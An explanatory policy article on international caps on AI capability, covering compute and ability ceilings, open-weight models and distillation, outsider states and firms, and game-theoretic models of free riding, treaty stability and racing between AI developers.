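# AI capability caps with many actors: free riders, holdouts and open-weight models

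## What a capability cap is and who can stay outside it

A capability cap is an agreement not to build or deploy AI systems above a stated level of ability, called the ceiling. A state or company that accepts the cap is a party to it. People who propose caps mostly fear that AI developers will soon build systems that nobody can control or that someone will turn into weapons. They want development to stop at a level that still looks safe while researchers work on the problem. So far, caps exist only as proposals.

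Most of these proposals start with the few leading companies and countries, because they could pass the cap soonest. But even if every party keeps to the cap, it can fail if someone who never signed builds the system the parties gave up. How bad this is depends on the harm in question. One more uncapped developer adds a little to total job losses, but a single developer is enough to build a system that escapes human control. For that second harm, the cap becomes a weakest-link problem, in which the outcome for everyone depends on the least restrained actor.

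### Training, running and copying a model

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, while running one copy takes far fewer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defines compute as the processing power needed for either activity. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single arithmetic step. Nvidia's H100 chip, which policy writers use as a standard of comparison, performs roughly 10^15 of them per second.

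The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given moment. Developers at the frontier usually keep their weights private and run the models for customers on their own servers, where they can refuse requests or close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, and the developer can't take the weights back. Private weights don't fully protect a leading developer from copying, because another developer can train a model on the leader's outputs with access only to those outputs, a method called distillation. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, proposes in a policy framework that large developers watch for unauthorized distillation and report it to the government and to each other.

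In December 2026 a few US companies lead, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on one broad index, with the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind. The gap varies by skill. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. In July, the British and American government testing institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found the earlier Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models on preliminary cyber tests. These comparisons cover only models that the public or the testers could access, and the leading companies may have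 had stronger ones in private.

### Where the parties can set the ceiling

The simplest ceiling to write into an agreement is a limit on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty based on such a limit. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. A separate limit of 10^23 covers further training of existing models. Developers had already exceeded the 10^24 ceiling when the draft appeared. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model.

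Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit on what models can do, but they settle for a limit on compute because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute is easier to measure, since inspectors can count chips and a developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it.

Compute is only a proxy for ability, and it becomes a less accurate one over time. Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 4 × 10^22 in three years. A limit fixed at 10^24 would then permit models far more capable than the ones it originally ruled out. Progress can also be sudden. On the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone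 cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. This is why Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that a compute limit will not pause AI development, even if the parties set it below current practice.

Even a strict compute limit seems likely to slow the search for better algorithms only partly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many of a catalog of past innovations could have been developed under various limits. Restricting each developer to the compute that trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have blocked only about half, and so would a limit of eight H100 chips. Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on certain AI research to their compute limit, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

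The parties could instead define the ceiling by tested abilities. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, suggests specifying the point at which AI systems that do AI research on their own are likely to pose severe risks. Anthropic's framework, which requires testing and disclosure but does not set a cap, combines compute and ability. It applies to large developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and the tests cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. The company expects that a threshold based on abilities may make sense later, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

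An ability ceiling is closer to what people care about, but it is only as good as the tests. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say the science of testing models is at an early stage. They add that a state testing a rival's model has to be sure it is the one the rival really uses.

Some people would put the ceiling much higher, at about the level of human experts. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the world pauses in the mid-2030s at "top-expert-dominating AI", which Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about the plan, describe as like humans but cheaper and faster. The ceiling's height affects who could stay outside the cap. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so a ceiling at that level would have many developers near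 it from the start. Far fewer could come near an expert-level ceiling at first. Followers, the developers still advancing behind the leaders, would reach it later, and by then the models they could copy from would be much stronger.

### Two actors and many

The textbook model of a cap between two rivals is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by breaking a deal whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. Suppose two developers each gain 3 a month if both respect the cap and 1 a month if both ignore it. If only one ignores it, that developer gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Breaking the cap therefore earns a developer 4 instead of 3 if its rival keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival breaks it. So both break it, and each ends up with 1. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no actor can gain by changing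 its own choice alone, even though the result can be bad for everyone.

Two rivals who face each other month after month can sustain a cap because each can respond to what the other did. Suppose a cap runs for a year, and one developer cheats in secret for k months before the rival notices and drops the cap too. The cheater gains 4k + (12 − k) over the year, against 36 for keeping the cap, so cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than eight months. The numbers are invented, but they show that a two-party cap depends on how fast each side can catch the other cheating. Scher and Thiergart wrote their report with this situation in mind, and suggest reading it as an account of how the United States and China would check each other.

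This reasoning assumes that responding late to a breach still does some good. If a few months above the cap produced an unbeatable lead, or a system beyond anyone's control, dropping the cap afterwards would be pointless. The reasoning also assumes that breaking the cap alone is attractive. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably kill its makers along with everyone else. A developer who believed this would score breaking the cap alone well below 3, and mutual restraint would then be an equilibrium without any threat of punishment. Two governments might conceivably come to share that fear, but among fifty actors, a single one who didn't share it would be enough to upset that equilibrium.

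Defection is also harder to detect when there are more actors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in the Chinese total, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Two governments monitoring each other's largest data centers can ignore most of the untraced chips, but anyone enforcing a cap on all actors has to account for them.

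Even if the parties detect a breach, they may not respond to it. With two actors, the victim of a breach loses a lot and has a strong reason to respond. With many, a small developer's breach may do each party little harm, while the obvious punishment, abandoning the cap, hurts all the parties that complied. They may reasonably let the breach pass, and the next developer will then expect to get away with one too. If the developer exceeding the cap never joined the agreement, it has broken no promise, and the parties have no bargain with it to withdraw from.

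The number of actors whose participation is crucial depends partly on policy. Scher and Thiergart observe that export controls on chips reduce the number of crucial governments by concentrating compute in fewer places. The number also depends on how long the cap has to last. Scher and colleagues guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next closest actor caught up.

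### Four kinds of outsider

A holdout is an actor that could affect the cap but declines to join it. It is also a free rider if it benefits from the parties' restraint without restraining itself. Outsiders differ considerably in how they can affect the cap and in whether a treaty between states can constrain them.

A state that refuses to sign can do the most damage. It can build its own data centers, train models above the ceiling and invite developers from capped countries to move in. A treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it, so the parties can only use persuasion, trade pressure or, at the extreme, force. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. A refusing state can also give the parties grounds to withdraw. Under the law of treaties, a fundamental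 and unforeseen change of circumstances can sometimes justify withdrawal, and Finke thinks a likely example would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the signatories. A state may still accept controls without signing. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, since Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

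A treaty would not normally bind a company in a non-party state, because treaties bind companies through governments, which promise to pass and enforce the necessary laws. The United States passed such a law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would oblige each party to stop every developer within its jurisdiction from exceeding the ceiling. A company whose government has made no such promise is free to train whatever it can afford. It still needs chips, and often customers and investors, and the parties may control some of these. Such a company could be a problem even if its government takes no interest in AI.

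A developer that releases its model's weights can undermine a cap even if it is based in a country that has joined the treaty and obeys every rule. A model just below the cap is legal, and once its weights are public, any developer trying to catch up can start from it. A treaty can restrict the release beforehand if it covers releases, but it can do little afterwards. Scher and colleagues concede that it isn't feasible to stop people from using the many powerful models whose weights are already public, and aim only to prevent large modifications to them. Plan A would have governments open up AI research to one another, but it advises against releasing frontier weights. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's reasoning that secret projects could build on such weights and that removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is trivial.

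That leaves the small group that downloads those weights. It could not train a frontier model from scratch. For now, it can mainly strip out safeguards, adapt a model to a purpose its developer would have refused, and extend the model's abilities somewhat with additional training. If the group lives in a party state, the law covers it in principle, but the police would have to find the group to enforce it. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. On their figures, such a cluster would need two years to reach the 10^24 limit for a new model, but only about ten weeks to reach the 10^23 limit for further training of an existing one. If the downloaded model is already dangerous, the group need not train anything. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that states would then have to monitor even the small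 clusters capable of running it, and concludes that never training such models would be far less burdensome.

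## Free riding in an agreement with many parties

No court can make a state join a capability cap, and a state that has joined can usually leave after giving notice. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no party gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. For three decades, economists have studied how many parties such an agreement can hold, mostly in the case of pollution treaties. The best-known result is from Barrett (1994), *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, which found that a treaty can do little to improve on no cooperation when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, reached much the same conclusion from a simpler model, which needs only a little arithmetic and fits an AI cap fairly well.

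### Twenty developers and a cap

Suppose each of N identical actors decides whether to restrain itself, which here means staying below the ceiling. An actor that restrains itself loses c, perhaps in profit or military advantage. It also makes the world a little safer, which gives every actor, including itself, a benefit of b. If z actors restrain themselves, each of them gets zb − c and each of the others gets zb.

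This is a many-player prisoner's dilemma if b is smaller than c and Nb is larger than c. The first condition means that no actor gains from its own restraint, and the second means that everyone gains if all N hold back.

Suppose there are twenty actors, with b = 1 and c = 3.5. With no agreement, nobody holds back and everyone gets zero. If all twenty hold back, each gets 20 − 3.5 = 16.5, or 330 in total. But any one of them could get 19 by not holding back while the other nineteen do.

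Barrett adds a treaty to this game. The actors first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose together whether to restrain themselves, based on what is best for them as a group. The non-signatories choose last and separately, and they never restrain themselves. Barrett assumes that signatories always keep their promises, so the treaty can fail only because actors decline to join.

A group of k parties breaks even or better if kb is at least c. The size of the self-enforcing coalition is the smallest whole number k that meets this condition. (If kb exactly equals c, the parties gain nothing, and Barrett's version requires one more party.) In the example, k is four. Each of the four parties gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, while each of the sixteen outsiders gets 4 for doing nothing. The total is 66, a fifth of what full cooperation would bring.

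Economists check such a coalition for internal stability, which means that no party wants to leave, and for external stability, which means that no outsider wants to join. Four parties pass both tests:

- If one of the four left, the other three would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 by continuing, so they would drop the cap. The leaver would end up with 0 instead of 0.5.
- If a fifth actor joined, it would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. It gets 4 by staying out.

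A cap with five parties would shrink to four. Any party could leave knowing that the other four would keep the cap, because they would still gain 0.5 each. The party that left would get 4 instead of 1.5. The same holds for any larger group. A party is willing to stay in only if the whole cap would collapse without it, as it would in a group of four but not in a larger one.

The outsiders in this example do eight times as well as the parties, so each actor would rather stay out, provided enough others join. Barrett compares the decision to the game of chicken. Because the actors are identical, the model doesn't determine which four will sign. But if they decide one after another, the first sixteen will stay out and the last four will join, because by then the cap depends on them. This gives a government a reason to announce early and publicly that it will never accept a cap, even if it would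 sign as a last resort.

Well before economists had a theory of treaties, Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves even when nobody else does, though they may resent the free riders. In Barrett's treaty game, k is also the size of the largest stable group.

Barrett presents this as a proof of a conjecture by the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that only a small number of actors can sustain full cooperation. In the proof, what counts as small depends on the ratio of c to b. If a country gives up 4 by restraining itself and every country gains 3, three countries are already too many for full cooperation. If it gives up 149 and every country gains 1, 150 countries can cooperate fully.

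### When nearly everyone signs

On this account, an agreement attracts more parties when each gives up more by holding back. Suppose that c in the twenty-actor example is 18.5. A group of eighteen would lose by holding back, so an agreement now needs nineteen, and nineteen sign. Each gets 0.5, the one outsider gets 19, and the total is 28.5. That is close to the 30 that full cooperation would bring, but only because the higher c has lowered the value of full cooperation.

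| Cost of restraint (c) | Parties | Each party gets | Each outsider gets | Total | Total if all 20 hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 66 | 330 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 105 | 210 |
| 18.5 | 19 | 0.5 | 19 | 28.5 | 30 |

As c rises, k rises but the gain from full cooperation, N(Nb − c), falls. Barrett concludes that the international system can keep all the world's countries in an agreement only when the agreement isn't really needed. In the example, all twenty sign only if c is at least 19, and full cooperation is then worth at most 20.

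In the middle row of the table, however, ten parties achieve more in total than four do, even though full cooperation would be worth less. So a cap with more signatories does not necessarily do less good. But the model does imply that the actors capture the smallest share of the possible gain when that gain is largest.

The danger can also be large when the gain from cooperation is small, because the gain includes only the benefit of restraint that actors would not have chosen on their own. Barrett's example is the ozone layer. The benefit of banning the chemicals that destroy it was so large relative to the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. AI could be similar, since b is larger than c for any government that expects superintelligence to kill its own people. A cap is hardest to organize when governments take the danger seriously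 but each expects to lose more than it gains from its own restraint.

### Punishments that the parties would carry out

Two rivals can keep a cap because each can respond if the other breaks it. Twenty actors could try to do the same by all promising to drop the cap forever if anyone breaks it, which game theorists call the grim strategy. In the example, a cheater would gain 2.5 in the month of the breach and then lose 16.5 every month afterwards. That looks like more than enough to deter anyone who cares about the future, and in theory it works for any number of actors. *The economics of international agreements*, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published in 1995, gives a pollution example in which the grim strategy holds any number of countries together if they value the next period's payoff at least half as much as the present one.

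But the parties can talk to each other after the breach. All twenty would be better off restarting the cap than punishing each other forever, and nothing prevents them from agreeing to do so. A party considering cheating can predict this. Barrett therefore counts a punishment only if it is renegotiation-proof, meaning that the actors who must carry it out would not, as a group, prefer to call it off.

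A milder strategy, called Getting-Even, can pass this test. An actor that cheats for a month must hold back the next month while the others do not, and then the cap resumes. During the punishment, each punisher gets b from the cheater's restraint and gives up nothing. If the punishers forgave the cheater at once, each would get Nb − c. They will therefore go through with the punishment only if b is at least Nb − c, which means N is at most 1 + c/b.

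With b = 1 and c = 3.5, the limit is 4.5, so four actors can sustain full cooperation, as in the treaty game. With five, each of the others gets 1 from punishing a cheater and 1.5 from forgiving it. With twenty, punishing still brings 1, but forgiving brings 16.5. Members of a larger group lose more by suspending the cap, so their threat to do so is less credible.

Two actors always pass the test, because c is larger than b, which puts the limit above two. The two-player case is therefore a poor guide to larger agreements. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, writes of a "huge qualitative difference" between two players and three. A cap that the United States and China could enforce on each other might fail if a third equal party joined, even if all three were patient and watched each other closely.

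If only a few parties do the punishing, the others still have a reason to argue for forgiveness. Suppose that three of the nineteen innocent actors drop the cap for a month and the other sixteen keep to it. Those sixteen get 13.5 each, compared with 16.5 under forgiveness. Barrett also lets the punishers compensate one another and finds that this doesn't raise the limit.

These results depend on the parties having no way to punish a cheater except suspending the cap. If they can also withhold something the cheater wants, such as chips or trade, they may be able to punish it with less harm to themselves. Barrett accepts that trade sanctions can sometimes sustain an agreement where the threat to withdraw cooperation cannot.

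### Cheating and staying out

Much of the work on AI agreements deals with verification, or how parties could catch each other cheating. Barrett's treaty game suggests that verification solves only part of the problem. In the game, every party that signs complies perfectly, yet only four of the twenty sign, so better inspections would not add signatories.

Barrett goes further and argues that an agreement able to deter actors from leaving will also deter cheating without any further measures. The worst a cheater can do is behave as if it had never joined, so a threat strong enough to keep it in the agreement is also strong enough to stop it from cheating. Harstad (2024) argues nearly the opposite in *On International Cooperation*, a survey of the theory of climate agreements: compliance can be harder to secure than participation. When a country openly stays out, the others cut back their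 own efforts from the start, but when a country cheats in secret, they carry on as promised until they notice.

Harstad's argument looks like the stronger of the two for an AI cap, at least where a developer could hide a training run for months. Harstad also shows that in a repeated game where the others notice a breach only some of the time, better monitoring lets the parties agree to deeper cuts without tempting anyone to cheat. So verification may allow a few parties to set a strict cap, even if it does little to bring in more parties.

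### Corrections to the 1994 model

In the treaty game, each actor either holds back or doesn't. In Barrett's earlier work, including the 1994 model, countries choose how much to cut, and each further cut costs more than the last. The FAO study works through one version with ten countries. With no agreement, each country gets a payoff of 3,800. With an agreement, three countries sign and get 4,600 each, while the other seven get 6,200 each. The total rises from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would have brought 200,000. A fourth signatory would get 5,600, less than the 6,200 it gets by staying out.

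Harstad shows that in the standard version of this model, a stable agreement can have at most three members, whatever the costs and benefits. Larger agreements are unstable because each new member makes everyone cut deeper, and the cost rises faster than the cuts do. The cuts deepen because the members choose them jointly, taking account of the harm each does to all the others. The parties to an AI cap face a similar choice about how high to set the ceiling. A larger group has more people to protect and may want a lower ceiling, which makes staying out more attractive. The parties could probably keep more members by accepting a higher one.

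Barrett (1994) also modelled the case where signatories move first and take into account how outsiders will respond. In computer simulations, anything from two countries to all of them could form a stable agreement. Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, point out that the simulations allowed emissions to fall below zero, which makes no sense for a pollutant. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved the model algebraically instead. With more than four countries, they found exactly one stable agreement, which has two, three or four signatories. At that size, the signatories are almost as badly off as they can be.

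Rubio and Ulph again found larger coalitions when they allowed for cases in which emissions reach zero and cannot fall further, so the corrected coalition sizes depend partly on how a model handles that limit. The finding that large coalitions achieve little has held up better. In *Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately* (an IEA is an international environmental agreement), Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2022) describe the larger coalitions in this literature as stable but of little benefit, which economists call the paradox of cooperation.

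### Ways to hold a larger group

Barrett assumes that a party leaving the agreement expects the others to stay if staying still benefits them as a group. Other economists have questioned this assumption. Harstad describes models in which the leaver looks further ahead and realizes that others may follow it out. If nobody can rejoin, this foresight changes the stable agreement sizes in the standard model to 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20 parties.

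The same reasoning applied to the twenty developers, with c at 3.5, gives stable groups of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. If all twenty have joined and one leaves, three more will follow, because groups of nineteen, eighteen and seventeen are not stable. The first developer to leave would then get 16, compared with 16.5 as a party, so it is better off staying. One major power's exit from an AI cap does seem likely to set off others. But the margin is thin, because a developer that expects only two others to follow would expect 17 and leave.

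A single agreement may also be the wrong design. Schelling asks whether the actors left outside one coalition could profit from forming another, and in the example they could. Five separate pacts of four would have all twenty actors holding back. Each member would still have a reason to stay, because leaving would end its pact, and it would lose 4 to save 3.5. Harstad cites work by Asheim and colleagues in which two agreements do better than one global treaty. The scheme depends on the pacts staying separate. A leaver's three former partners might join another pact instead of giving up, and the leaver would then get 19 and lose nothing.

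Harstad's own work also considers how long the agreement lasts. It assumes that countries invest in clean technology between negotiations, and that those that have invested most get the worst terms in the next round. If an expected member stays out, the others sign only a short agreement, hoping to bring it in soon. Because new talks are coming, they invest less, and the extra pollution also harms the absent country. This threat can keep more countries in the agreement. An AI cap has no obvious equivalent of clean technology, though research into making stronger systems safe might come close.

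### How well the assumptions fit AI

The twenty-actor example assumes that benefits add up, that an actor always gives up the same amount by holding back, and that all actors are equal. None of these assumptions is quite true of AI, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction.

Benefits add up if each developer that holds back makes everyone safer by the same amount. This is roughly true for harms such as job losses, but not for weakest-link problems such as loss of control, and it can also fail for ordinary harms. Schelling contrasts shipowners who pay for a lighthouse with whalers who agree to limit their catch. The shipowners benefit from the light however many others use it without paying, but the whalers gain nothing if enough outsiders keep hunting. The number of whalers outside the agreement therefore matters more to them than the number inside it.

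An AI cap would resemble the whalers' agreement if outsiders could take over the chips and customers that the parties gave up. Economists call this shift of restricted activity to outsiders leakage. If leakage canceled 40 percent of the benefit in the example, b would fall to 0.6, and the cap would need six parties to be worthwhile, with each gaining only 0.1.

How much a party loses by holding back probably depends on how many others do the same, and the loss could rise or fall as more join. A capped company loses customers to every uncapped rival, so restraint may hurt it less as more rivals join. Barrett allows for this by assuming that each additional party helps the other parties more than it helps outsiders. In one of Barrett's examples, a party gives up 10 and gets 3 for every party, itself included, while an outsider gets 2 for every party. In groups larger than those Barrett considers,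 these numbers produce a tipping point. Once eight others have joined, a ninth ends up with 17 by joining and 16 by staying out, and everyone after that also does better by joining.

Schelling's whalers illustrate the opposite case, since the more the others hold back, the more whales an outsider catches. If all the leading developers stopped at the cap, the one company willing to exceed it would be the only seller of the most capable AI, and its government might gain a military advantage. That temptation seems likely to outweigh the relief of having fewer uncapped rivals, unless the parties can keep the holdout from selling in their markets.

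The actors are also far from equal. Schelling allows for this by counting an actor with twice the influence on others and twice the stake in the outcome as a coalition of two.

Suppose the twenty units in the example are shares of the world's compute instead of separate developers, and restraint costs 11.5 per unit. A cap then has to cover twelve units. If every actor held one unit, twelve actors would have to join. But if three actors held five, four and three units, those three could form a self-enforcing cap. None of them could leave without ending it, because the other two would hold at most nine units. The three would gain however many small developers held the other eight units. At the original cost of 3.5 per unit, an actor with four units would hold back even without an agreement, because its restraint would cost 14 and bring it a benefit of 16.

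However, concentration doesn't settle who joins. The actors with five and four units could also reach twelve units with three small developers, leaving the third large developer able to free ride. Only an actor with more than eight of the twenty units would be indispensable. Inequality can also do harm. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, found that differences between countries can break up an agreement that would be stable among equals.

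Schelling's shortcut also assumes that an actor's stake grows with its influence, which may not be true of AI companies. A company with a quarter of the world's compute would give up a lot of revenue by stopping, but its owners would bear only a small part of the harm if the technology went wrong. If the actor with five units bore the full loss from restraint, 57.5, but got the benefit of only one unit, 12, joining would leave it much worse off. A government answers for far more of the people who would be harmed, so the shortcut fits a cap among a few governments better than a voluntary one among the companies that own the chips.

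## How the number of competitors changes the chance of a breach

The arithmetic in the twenty-developer example doesn't apply to weakest-link problems such as loss of control, where the benefit of a partial cap depends on how the danger arises.

### Harms that add up and harms that one actor can cause

If any system above the ceiling would eventually escape control, a cap that covers nineteen of twenty developers only delays the danger until the twentieth exceeds the ceiling. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds this assumption into a model of two firms developing a dangerous technology, in which the risk of disaster depends only on how far the leading firm has gone.

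Suppose instead that each developer above the ceiling independently has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If all twenty developers exceed the ceiling, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 88 percent. If ten of them stop, it is 65 percent. The first developer to stop lowers the risk by just over one percentage point, while the last lowers it by ten. Partial compliance therefore reduces the risk, but each developer's restraint reduces it most when nearly all the others are already holding back.

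Loss of control could fit either description, depending on whether the danger comes from the technology itself or from mistakes that one developer might make and another avoid. Some misuse, such as AI-assisted fraud, does harm that adds up across many models and criminals, whereas a single group with a single model might be enough to start a pandemic. When one group is enough, the number of developers above the ceiling may matter less than whether any of them lets strangers use its system freely.

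Military advantage is relative, so a government cares how far a particular rival has got ahead and may hardly worry about an ally above the ceiling. Fear of a rival's lead also works against the cap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. A government could therefore accept that one breach endangers everyone and still breach the cap if it expected someone else to do so first.

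### Trusting everyone at once

A pure weakest-link cap does prevent free riding. Suppose that each actor loses 4 by complying, and gains 10 if all of them comply but nothing if even one does not. An actor that breaks the cap while everyone else complies avoids losing 4 but gives up the gain of 10. Full compliance is therefore an equilibrium, with a net gain of 6 for each actor. Universal noncompliance is also an equilibrium, with zero for each, because an actor that complied alone would lose 4 and gain nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

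An actor should comply if it thinks the chance that all the others will comply is above 0.4, because at 0.4 the expected gain of 10 × 0.4 equals the loss from complying. If the others decide independently, the confidence an actor needs in each of them rises quickly with their number. With two actors, each has to think the other is just over 40 percent likely to comply. With six, the required likelihood for each of the other five is about 83 percent, the fifth root of 0.4. With twenty-one, it is about 95.5 percent.

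Some leading developers talk as if they were in this position. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought a pause would be worth advocating if every other competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal was very hard to get.

The actors can avoid much of this guesswork if they commit publicly and one at a time. The last actor sees that all the others have complied and gains 6 by joining them. The one before it can foresee this and so complies too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Fudenberg and Koh prove something similar for their two firms, and note that the argument extends to any number. As the technology advances, the risk eventually becomes so high that a firm would rather stop than go on alone. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and it is common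 knowledge that both are rational, neither goes past that point.

The argument is fragile, though. Racing forever can become an equilibrium if news of a stop travels slowly, or if a firm suspects that its rival is of a type that never stops. In a simplified version of the model, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low. At middling trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and at high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. Faster detection can make things worse for a while at middling trust, because a firm that would quickly notice its rival stopping takes less risk by waiting for the rival to stop first.

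These results on trust are for two firms, and more firms would probably make trust harder to sustain. If each firm independently has a 95 percent chance of being rational, the chance that all of a firm's rivals are rational falls from 95 percent with one rival to 38 percent with nineteen.

### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can breach a cap even when no developer is selfish or distrusts the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who all want only what is best for everyone, but who each judge for themselves whether an initiative would be good. It shows that someone will undertake the initiative more often than is best, because the most optimistic agent in effect decides for the group. Under a cap, that agent might be a developer that sincerely believes its new model is safe and the cap is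 out of date.

If each of n actors independently has a probability p of breaching the cap, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 2 percent, this is about 10 percent for five actors and 64 percent for fifty. Adding years raises the chance in the same way as adding actors. If p is 2 percent per year, the chance of at least one breach among five actors over ten years is also 64 percent.

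The formula assumes that actors decide independently, which may well be false. Suppose that in nine years out of ten no actor would breach the cap, but in the tenth, perhaps after a discovery that makes larger models look safe, each has a 20 percent chance of breaching it. The average for each actor is still 2 percent a year, but the yearly chance of a breach among fifty actors is now about 10 percent instead of 64 percent. Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they probably share many of their errors. They also differ in ability, so adding forty-five companies that cannot afford to exceed the cap does not raise the risk until they can.

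*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating the curse as a flaw inherent in being an agent. An actor that knows it can err, and that others face the same choice, has a reason to hold back more than its own judgment suggests. To keep the combined risk at 2 percent among fifty actors, each would have to hold back a lot more, lowering its own chance of a breach to about 0.04 percent. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage actors from going ahead alone. A cap can be seen as a formal version of that principle, but it restrains only those who accept it.

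### More teams in the race

So far, p has not depended on the number of actors. But more rivals could also make each actor more willing to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

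A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number is 1 or more. Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the level of safety once teams have begun to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

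| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When μ is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting safety, and adding teams raises the risk in every row. When μ is high, capability matters more and the risk is generally lower. Extra teams then reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team rarely wins against four others. If everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, and that lead tends to shrink as more teams enter.

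In this model, it is always safest for the teams to know nothing about each other, but this may not count against the openness that a verified cap needs. The teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other. They also cannot stay out of the race, so someone always builds the AI. They learn from each other how close the race is, whereas the parties to a cap would mainly want to know whether the others had stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, learning this promptly makes it possible to stop together.

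Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, similarly finds that catastrophe becomes more likely as the number of labs grows. In Gan's model, labs choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all of them. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. It stops rising at four because the labs are already devoting the largest share of compute to capability research that the model allows.

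Each lab bears only part of the danger it adds by moving faster, and that part shrinks as the number of labs grows. With two labs, each accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by at least 0.05. The threshold rises to 0.083 with three labs and 0.106 with four.

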